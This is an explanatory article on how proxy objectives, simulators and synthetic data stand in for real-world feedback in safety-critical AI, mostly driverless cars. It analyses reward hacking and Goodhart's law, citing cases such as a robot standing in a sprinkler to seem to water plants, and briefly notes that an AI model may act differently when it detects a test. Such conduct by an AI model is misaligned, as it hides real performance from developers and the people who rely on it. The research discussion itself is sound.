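# Proxy objectives, simulation and synthetic data as substitutes for real-world feedback in safety-critical AI

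## What counts as a substitute for real-world feedback?

Developers of machine-learning systems need feedback, or information about how well a system has done. The most direct kind is *real-world feedback*, which is information about the outcome that matters, observed where the system is in use. For a driving system, that means crashes and injuries on public roads; for software that reads X-rays, it means what later happened to the patients. Such outcomes are often rare, slow to appear, private, or too dangerous to produce on purpose, so developers use a *substitute*, such as a quantity they can measure, a simulator, artificial data, or evaluations by another machine. Substitutes are common in engineering and many of them work, but they can fail in several distinct ways.

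### A braking system trained in a simulator

Developers of automatic emergency braking want fewer people to get hurt. This is their *true objective*, the outcome they want whether or not anyone can measure it. They cannot train the software on thousands of real crashes, so they train it in a simulator, a program that computes how cars and roads would respond. They score the software on a quantity the simulator calculates at every instant, such as the distance to the car ahead. This score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that developers use to train or judge a system in place of the true objective. The software learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action (here, how hard to brake) based on what it observes.

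In *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad (2020) trained a controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one of their two scenarios, the simulated car starts 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at 30 to 100 km/h, and the controller sets the brake or throttle every tenth of a second. The controller receives a constant reward for each step in a safe state, a penalty for stopping too early, and a penalty for a collision that grows with the square of the car's speed. A "collision" here means coming within 5 metres of the obstacle, even if nothing touches. The controller is also given the true distance, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. This setup substitutes the 5-metre rule for a crash and CARLA for the road. The two substitutes can fail separately, because even a perfect simulator would not make the 5-metre rule a more accurate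 measure of crashes.

The reward for simulated cruise control in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a penalty when the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the safe distance, and the penalty grows as the gap shrinks.

Distance to the car ahead can be a poor proxy for safety because it ignores the car behind. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) simulated three vehicles in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can, the last does the same after a delay, and the strategy under test controls the middle one. They measured harm by the squared difference in speed at impact, weighted by the vehicles' masses. Of the four strategies they compared, the worst was to brake as hard as possible to gain distance from the vehicle in front. This strategy did more harm on average when the vehicles started further apart. The middle vehicle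 could brake harder than the last one and began 0.3 seconds sooner, so a longer gap gave the difference in speed more time to build up before the rear impact. In one situation, a policy that had learned to reduce total harm accelerated before braking hard.

The experiment's measure of harm is itself a proxy, computed by the simulator and chosen because speed at impact correlates with injury. The experiment involved no real injuries. Researchers often treat a better proxy as the truth.

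### Six kinds of substitute

The distance score fails because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formally describes this kind of proxy as an objective that refers to only *J* of the *L* attributes of the world that the designer cares about, where *J* is smaller than *L*. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

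Other proxies measure something different that usually moves with the true objective. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy correlated if its correlation with the true objective is above zero over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. In their traffic simulation, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The base policy is a model of ordinary human driving, under which higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The condition about the base policy matters most, because training replaces that policy with another, under which the correlation may not hold.

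It also yields a definition of *reward hacking*: doing well on the proxy objective while doing worse on the true one than a trusted reference policy. If $J(\pi, R)$ is the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ collects, a policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking when

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

A policy that gains less than its developers hoped, yet still beats the reference, does not count.

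A proxy can belong to both groups, because a score that omits features may still correlate with the true objective. The table lists four more kinds.

| Kind of substitute | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that omits features | A score built from some of the things the developers care about | Ranking content on revenue and engagement, with no term for community well-being |
| Correlated proxy | A quantity that moves with the true objective under ordinary behaviour | Average vehicle speed, for total commuting time |
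| Proxy label in recorded data | An entry in existing records that developers treat as the right answer | The path one human driver took, for all the safe paths |
| Simulator | A program that computes how the world responds to the system's actions | CARLA, for a public road |
| Synthetic cases | Generated examples that nobody observed | Computer-made scenes of highway roadworks |
| Machine-generated judgement | A model's verdict in place of a person's | A model that grades a chatbot's answers |

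A proxy label can cause a good answer to be marked wrong. For example, if the driver in a recording passed an obstacle on the left, a planner that passes it just as safely on the right loses points. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the structural faults of scoring against recordings. *Synthetic data* are records, images, cases or conversations that someone generated rather than observed. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that they remain synthetic even when the generator learned from real measurements.

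Developers routinely use machine-generated judgements to train chatbots. They collect people's preferences between answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts those preferences, and train the chatbot on the model's scores. When Laidlaw and colleagues studied this practice, they used a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy, so both relied on machine-generated judgements.

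Most tests mix real and artificial parts. Lambertenghi and colleagues split a driving test into six parts: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and braking hardware, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each can be real or simulated. For example, a real car can brake for virtual traffic on an empty track. Calling that test "simulated" or "real" would hide what it can establish.

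### Training and testing

Developers use the same substitutes for two purposes, one of which is training. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy in response to the substitute, so the policy can come to depend on the substitute's errors. This is related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reward. In 13 of them, they found rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes, rather than for outcomes. A penalty on changing lanes also discourages a driver from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian.

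During testing the policy stays fixed, and an error in the substitute distorts what testers conclude about the policy. Many simulated tests of self-driving cars pass or fail the car on an "out-of-bound" measure, roughly whether it leaves its lane. It is unclear whether this measure is a meaningful test of safety, according to *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024).

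A test becomes a slow form of training when developers keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven driving models on 269 road turns from three simulators. Five of the models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these five passed 64% of the turns from their home simulator and 36% of those from the other two. Some of the five had not been trained on their home simulator's scenes, but their developers may have selected them for their scores on it.

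### Replayed recordings and closed-loop simulation

There are two ways to test a driving policy off the road. In an *open-loop* test, or replay, the system receives recorded inputs, and its outputs are scored but don't affect the inputs that follow. In *closed-loop* simulation, each action moves the simulated car, and the next camera image shows the view from its new position. If the braking system reacts half a second late in closed loop, the obstacle is nearer in the next frame. In a replay, the next frame is the same whether the system reacts late or on time, because the human driver in the recording did the braking. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that replay therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

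Models that score well on recorded frames can do much worse when they drive in closed loop. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores four-second plans made from recorded frames. On its turns, four leading models produced successful plans 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. When Gao and colleagues let the same models drive in closed loop, they passed only 9–68% of turns, even under a more relaxed rule. Inside junctions, one model's planned path strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when the car was placed where the human driver had been, and on 12% when the model continued from positions it had reached itself. Small heading errors caused many of the failures. When the simulated car was rotated by 4 degrees at the entry to a junction, towards the model's weak side, the model failed a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5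 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

Replay scores still carry some information, and how much depends on what they measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published replay results with published closed-loop results. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores. Across eight, NAVSIM's own score, which checks whether a plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores. Eight planners is a small sample. The result also conflicts less with the failed turns than it seems to, because a rank correlation helps a developer guess which of two planners will drive better but doesn't measure how often either will leave the road.

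Replay is still useful because it is inexpensive and repeatable, and its inputs are real. The roadworks dataset *WorkIng* (2026) contains both real recordings and CARLA scenes, but closed-loop testing was possible only in the CARLA scenes because a recording cannot react. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulation with replay. The simulator generates the system's own view, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Those vehicles do not react either, which is a serious limit for the braking system because the car behind would drive exactly as it did in the recording.

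### Four assumptions

A conclusion drawn from a substitute can rest on up to four assumptions, depending on the substitute. For example, developers who measure a proxy on real roads don't have to assume that a simulator is faithful. If a simulator could count real injuries, they would not need a proxy.

The *tracking assumption* is that the proxy still follows the true objective under the behaviour that training produces. If it is false, the score keeps rising while the outcome stalls or gets worse, as when simulated cars raised average speed by blocking a motorway's on-ramps. Evidence from before training cannot show whether the assumption holds, because a proxy that follows the objective for human drivers may not do so for the new policy.

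Using simulators or synthetic data in place of real-world feedback relies on the *fidelity assumption* that they reproduce whatever affects the conclusion being drawn. If they do not, the conclusion holds only for the simulator. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation, and only some of it matters for any given question. Predicting stopping distances, for example, requires the right tyre friction but not photorealistic graphics. Developers can check which differences matter with a *paired test*, running the same case in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this with two intermediate steps that mix real and virtual elements, to see which failures carry over.

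A simulator can lack contextual factors as well as physics. A *contextual factor* is a feature of the place, people or institutions around a system that changes its real effect but is absent from the substitute. Knox and colleagues mention driving culture, which differs between regions. Another is that a driver may lose confidence in a system that brakes unnecessarily, and switch it off.

The *coverage assumption* is that training and testing include the conditions the system will meet in use, in known proportions. Dubey and colleagues always placed their stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, so their results for that scenario don't show how the system would respond to a child who steps out 15 metres ahead. The proportions matter because most tests report an average. On HUGSIM, one of the three simulators in the study of turns, 81% of scenarios insert extra vehicles, and a failed turn lowers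 the overall score only slightly. Two models with the same overall score of 0.46 passed 51% and 68% of the turns, a difference that would matter to a buyer whose route has many junctions.

The last assumption is the *same-behaviour assumption*, that the system acts in a test as it would in use. If it does not, a good result shows only how the system behaves when tested. The assumption is fairly safe for a simple brake controller, which computes the same command from the same inputs, provided the developers ship the software they tested. It is weaker for a system that can detect signs of a test, such as a general-purpose AI model reading an obviously invented scenario. Reproducing the details that affect the outcome, which is what fidelity ordinarily means, may not help, because other details can still reveal the test.

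### False confidence and false alarms

A poor simulator can mislead its users in two ways, usually called *false confidence* and *false alarms*, the terms Lambertenghi and colleagues use. It creates false confidence when it is easier than reality, because failures that would occur on the road never show up. It creates false alarms when it produces failures that do not recur in reality, so engineers spend time on faults in the simulator. One simulator can do both. For example, a braking test that supplies the exact distance to the obstacle can create false confidence about a car whose camera is dazzled by low sun, and the same simulator may draw pedestrians so badly that a sound vision system misses them.

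False confidence is the more dangerous error for the public because the failure first appears in use. False alarms waste work, and a team that has seen many of them may also dismiss a real fault as another artefact. In training, false confidence leaves a policy unprepared, while false alarms teach it to avoid harmless things.

Gao and colleagues partly checked the turning study for false alarms by replaying the recorded human drives through the same scoring. The humans had driven these roads in reality, yet on one simulator, Odyssey, their recorded drives failed 11% of the turns for leaving the road. Either some drivers did cut the corner, or the reconstruction has some road edges in the wrong place. Even if the edges are wrong, such false alarms are far too few to explain the models' results on Odyssey, where no released model passed more than 41% of the turns. But a replayed drive follows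 a stored path without using the simulated images, so this check cannot detect failures caused by unrealistic images. They examined image artefacts separately and found that these did not account for the failures. A paired test on real junctions would be stronger evidence.

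## Why not learn from the real world directly?

Most developers would prefer real-world feedback if they could get it. They use substitutes because of several obstacles, including the rarity of serious failures. That obstacle has changed the most, now that driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

### Learning by crashing

A policy that learns by trial and error will sometimes crash, which can kill someone on a road but only lowers a score in a simulator. Even software well past early development can be far too dangerous to train in traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about 3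 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. At that rate, 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would crash about 180 times a day. The crash rate comes partly from simulation, so the rate on public roads could be quite different, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower before trial and error in traffic looked acceptable.

Developers test unfinished systems on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. This protects people but cuts off the feedback, because once the operator brakes, nobody can observe whether the car would have hit anything. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, describes how developers analyse the incident afterwards to work out what the car would have done alone. Even in a real road test, then, the outcome can be calculated rather than observed. Letting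 a system learn from imagined behaviour also avoids the danger, provided the imagined consequences are right.

### Late outcomes and private records

Suppose hospital software marks a chest scan as clear and misses a small tumour. The mistake may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms, perhaps years later, and by then the developers may have replaced the software several times. To improve it sooner, they need an earlier signal, such as whether a radiologist agrees with its reading of the scan.

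Crash data arrive sooner, but still with a delay. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which compared driverless cars with human drivers based on crashes from 2021 to 2024.

Some real-world records are private, which limits what researchers can learn from them. US companies must report their automated cars' crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, but not the miles driven. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged that 89 of Waymo's reported crashes, 50 of Cruise's and 10 of Zoox's were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Of the three companies, only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise's and Zoox's counts are high or low for the distance driven. Patients'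 records are closed to protect confidentiality, and some developers of medical software have used invented patients instead, as IBM did for its cancer-treatment adviser.

### Tests that nobody may run

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, California required a trained driver behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle on its public roads. Developers there could not lawfully observe the most important outcome, how the car performed with no one ready to take over. California now allows driverless cars, and Waymo's have driven 82 million miles without a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

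Other tests are too dangerous to run even where the law allows them. Nobody can restage a fatal crash with people in the cars, so Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less surprising than it looks, because software that keeps to the speed limit and doesn't drive drunk would not start many of these crashes. Reconstructing human crashes also cannot reveal the ones that only software would cause. In biology, having a volunteer build a weapon to measure how much a chatbot helped would be both illegal and dangerous, so evaluators use restricted tests instead.

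### The arithmetic of rarity

Although 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, deaths were rare per mile, at 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A developer could try to show that a driverless fleet is no deadlier than that by driving it, but would need to know how many miles without a death would be enough.

Let $r$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$ when $r$ is tiny. For 95% confidence, $n$ must be large enough that a fleet with death rate $r$ would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

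$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

With $r = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, this comes to about 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock give. The 95% is how often a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would fail the test, not the probability that the tested fleet is safe.

Even a safe fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would also average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, with only about a 22% chance of having none. A single death wouldn't prove the fleet unsafe, but it would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

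A developer who wants to show more than "no worse than people" needs far more driving. Kalra and Paddock worked out the mileage for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if that is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
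| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so large because precision depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The third row assumes the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Accepting a 50% chance lowers the requirement from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. A fleet only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

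Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, a larger fleet than any they knew of. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and that developers would need other methods, including simulation.

They also warned that the human fatality rate changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. The required distance without a death falls from about 272 million miles at the lower rate to 214 million at the higher one, so the test is easier for autonomous vehicles when human drivers do worse.

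### What driverless fleets have now driven

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five US metropolitan areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

Waymo chose the human benchmark, and its choices affect the size of the reduction. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment for underreporting, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

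Other comparisons also found fewer crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own research and covered 56.7 million miles, the most of any peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites. It sorted crashes into eleven types, and according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. IIHS used federal crash reports and about 50 million driverless miles, and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The 68% estimate rests on 64 crashes that researchers judged a person would have reported. Results varied by city, with an overall crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

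On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars have therefore been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the mileage doesn't yet show the same for deaths. The 271.3 million miles almost exactly match the distance in the zero-failure calculation, but that calculation applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities.

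Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human rate would produce, or 3 instead of about 58. So at most about 3 of its crashes can have been fatal, apart from any for which it could not obtain a police report. But at the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would also result in about 3 deaths. The data are therefore compatible with a fleet that has killed nobody and with one that is no better than human drivers at avoiding deaths. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes the second possibility less likely if deaths and serious injuries fall together, which is a reasonable assumption but uses serious injury as a proxy for death.

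In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to the company's suggestion that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that at that pace it would need perhaps 20 years without a death just to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. The fleet has since grown so fast that the 20-year estimate no longer applies, but showing this still takes a great deal of driving because deaths are rare.

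### Why new software needs new evidence

The zero-failure formula assumes the same rate $r$ for every mile. Changing the driving software may change $r$, so miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. With learned software, it is hard to judge how alike they are by reading the change. Retraining a network on more pictures of cyclists can also alter how it responds to motorcycles, or how it behaves at an ordinary junction that the old version handled reliably. Changes that don't affect driving, such as a new menu on the passenger's screen, leave the old evidence intact.

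Waymo's headline crash figures pool every software release. The company correctly says that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and it adds that researchers commonly pool versions when they study other safety systems. The pooled figures show whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but the latest release could be worse than the average without noticeably changing them.

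If a release drove 10 million miles before being replaced, it would have about 7 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with 38 at the human rate. The developers could say with confidence that it was safer than human drivers, but not that it was as safe as the previous release. If it were 50% more dangerous, it would have about 10 injury crashes, but an unchanged system would have 10 or more about one time in seven by chance. For serious injuries, 10 million miles would be too few even to show that the release was safer than human drivers, because that would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

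The data that best establish a fleet's safety always come from software that its developers may already have replaced. Waymo assesses each candidate release against acceptance criteria before it goes on the road, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. Simulation has an advantage here because a team can run the same thousand situations on the old and new versions overnight. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that road testing is not enough, partly because new versions need new evidence and partly because the tests endanger other road users.

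### When real outcomes become affordable

The argument against substitutes is that most of these obstacles are practical ones that shrink over time. Kalra (2016) made this point in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Driving the miles for the zero-failure test would take 100 cars more than 12 years, but 10,000 cars only six weeks. She called widespread deployment the true test and warned that overly strict safety standards might prevent it from ever happening.

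For injury crashes, her argument has largely come true. The best way to find out whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in Phoenix is to count the crashes. A simulator would give a less direct answer that relies on the simulation being realistic, and a developer who preferred the simulated figure would need a good explanation.

But those 10,000 cars have to be on the road before they can produce the evidence, so whoever approves the first large fleet must decide on other grounds. Waymo's record also provides little evidence about icy roads, because its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and a company with 20 cars cannot use that record to show that its own cars are safe.

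Real crashes provide little training data, and they become rarer as the system gets safer. Waymo's 271 million miles contain only about 180 injury crashes, and a fleet ten times as safe would have about 18 over the same distance. A sample of 180 is plenty for comparing two crash rates but very little for teaching a network how hard to brake, since each crash has its own road, weather and drivers, and the injury report doesn't show which earlier action would have prevented it. Developers can learn from the far more numerous near misses and hard stops in their recordings, but a near miss is a proxy for a crash, so training on it again assumes that the proxy tracks the real outcome.

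## Why does optimising a substitute make it less reliable?

Measures tend to fail once they become targets, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples of such measures: test scores for education and GDP for welfare. The law doesn't explain why a measure fails, and many measures stay useful after people start aiming at them. A developer who trains a braking system on its distance to the car ahead therefore can't use the law to predict when the score will stop reflecting safety, or how much training that takes.

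### Features that the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one way this can happen. They describe the world by a list of numerical features, and true value rises with each one. The features draw on shared resources, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the function $C$ also rises with each feature. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and an optimiser keeps moving the world towards feasible states with higher proxy scores.

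If this process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, which would free some budget without changing the proxy score. Using that budget on a feature that the proxy counts would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

The theorem applies to an omitted feature if it uses resources that could otherwise raise the score, even if the feature doesn't directly interfere with the score. It doesn't cover features that share no resources with the score. For example, tuning a car to keep its distance creates no reason to dim its brake lights.

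In the content-recommendation example, true value is the sum of four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. An optimiser that counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started their simulation from a state with plenty of content diversity and community well-being. For every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy, true value rose, levelled off, and then fell below its starting point.

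Neth works through a smaller case with two features, $x$ and $y$, which could stand for happiness and beauty. Both have a floor of zero. True value is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each further unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. In the best feasible state, features $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32 and true value is 6.64. The proxy's optimum is $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, where true value is only 4.25.

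Neth's model leaves open which route the optimiser takes. Suppose it starts at (3, 3), uses up the unspent budget first, and only then begins to cut $y$:

| Point on the route | $x$ (proxy score) | $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| No unspent budget left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| $y$ cut by one | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| $y$ cut by two | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

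The proxy score rises on every line. True value rises with it while some of the budget is unused, then falls faster and faster. On the last line, $x$ rises by 0.08 while $y$ falls by 1. A developer who watched only the proxy would see only that progress was slowing, which is normal in training.

An optimiser that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, still ends at a point worth 4.25, which this time is a gain. But the same kind of route passes through (4, 2), worth 6, so continuing to the end loses most of the benefit.

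### When the end is worse than the start

The theorem alone doesn't establish that optimising a proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted features to their minimum values may be optimal, and Neth gives an example where it is. True value is $x + 2y$, the budget is $x + y \le 5$, and the proxy is $y$. Both features cost the same and $y$ is worth twice as much, so spending the whole budget on $y$ maximises both the proxy and true value. Showing harm therefore requires a further condition on how much the omitted features matter.

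Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness. It requires that, for every level of true value, the set of states that reach that level and fit the budget, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction eventually drops true value below the level or breaks the budget. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value down to any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

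Neth objects that the argument depends too heavily on the proviso. Compactness does not determine whether the optimiser ends with a gain or a loss. The two-feature example satisfies compactness, yet the optimiser that starts at (2, 2) ends up ahead because $y$ cannot go below zero. If the floor for $y$ were −1, the end point would be worth about 3.3, and the same start would lead to a loss.

It is also too strict, because it excludes every true objective with a lower limit on value. Every feasible state meets that minimum, and the set of feasible states has no lower boundary, since having less of a feature always uses fewer resources. Neth illustrates this by passing $x + y$ through an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the optimiser still ends in the same corner, but compactness fails. This objection matters for safety because many safety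 objectives are bounded. For example, the share of trips that end without an injury cannot go below zero.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The proxy's optimum then cannot be the best state. *Actual balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. The two-feature example meets minimal balance wherever the optimiser starts. It meets actual balance from (3, 3), because no state with $y = 0$ is worth more than 4.25, but not from (2, 2).

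Actual balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion, because the theorem already puts the omitted features at their minimum values and the condition adds only that this is worse than the start. Still, developers can use it to try to work out whether the score omits anything whose complete loss no improvement in the score could make up for. For a braking system scored on the distance to the car ahead, protection from being hit from behind is a plausible candidate. Developers need only judge which outcomes are worse than the present one, without putting numbers on them. Compactness, by contrast, can hold or fail depending on the numerical scale.

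### What it is worth paying to measure the true objective

When the true objective is expensive to measure, the size of the loss matters as well as its direction. Let $u$ be true value and $s^*$ the state in which the proxy optimiser ends. Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the gap between the best feasible state and that end point:

$$\ell_1 = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*).$$

Finding and optimising the true objective instead of the proxy is worthwhile when $c \le \ell_1$, where $c$ measures the resources this requires, in the same units as value. In the two-feature example, $\ell_1$ is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4.

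Neth also defines the *actual proxy loss*, the value of the starting state minus that of the end point. It is 1.75 for the start at (3, 3) and −0.25 for the start at (2, 2). When it is positive, the developer would do better to leave things alone than to optimise the proxy. Leaving things alone at (3, 3) yields 6, so measuring the true objective is worth at most about 0.64 there. At (2, 2), optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing, so measuring the true objective is worth up to the full 2.4.

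The rule is hard to apply because nobody can calculate $\ell_1$ without knowing the true objective. A developer could estimate it by measuring real outcomes for a small sample, but that already incurs part of the expense that the rule is supposed to help the developer decide whether to take on.

### How far training goes

All of these long-run results describe the state in which optimisation ends. They don't establish how quickly the omitted features decline or whether a given training run gets close to that state. Neth acknowledges this, and adds that it would be foolish to count on being dead before a proxy fails. Real training stops at some point, and a run that stopped on the second line of the table would have succeeded.

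Knowing when to stop optimising a proxy requires some knowledge of true value. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse overall, but concedes that the harm may appear late or have causes unrelated to the optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy during optimisation so that it always includes the features to which true value is currently most and least sensitive. Under their assumptions, this reaches the best state, but the developer must be able to measure every feature. Neth points out that such a developer would have little need for a proxy.

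### Correlation under one policy

Average vehicle speed is not one of the components of commuting time, so it doesn't fit the description of a proxy that simply omits features. Laidlaw and colleagues cover such cases with their definition of a correlated proxy. Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tilde R(s,a)$ the proxy reward. Let $J$ be the average of each reward under the base policy, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The proxy is correlated if

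$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

$r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each situation and action weighted by how often the base policy produces it. Anything the base policy never does has a weight of zero, so the two rewards can differ there by any amount without changing $r$. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so data on human driving contain almost no information about how this affects commuting times, and $r$ can be high even if the two rewards differ greatly when a car does stop there.

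The condition is deliberately weak, requiring only some correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Earlier researchers tried to define an unhackable proxy and found that only rescaled copies of the true reward qualified. Requiring some correlation still excludes cases such as using the negative of the true reward as a proxy, where training would make things worse but nobody would call it reward hacking.

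Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on correlated proxies in five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Base policy | After training on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
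| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the tomato task, a small grid world, the proxy gave the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. Optimising the proxy pushed true reward below the base policy's in all five tasks. To prevent this kind of drop, some training methods penalise a policy for moving away from its base policy. The results don't show how often correlated proxies fail, because researchers had already used several of these tasks as examples of reward hacking. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger reward model that served as the true objective, because with enough optimisation the chatbot could hack that too.

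Neth connects correlated proxies to the theorem about omitted features. Suppose the true objective is $x$ alone and the proxy is $y$, which happened to rise with $x$ in the past. The proxy omits $x$, so if $x$ and $y$ draw on the same budget, the optimiser pushes $x$ to its minimum and the correlation disappears.

### Do more capable learners do more damage?

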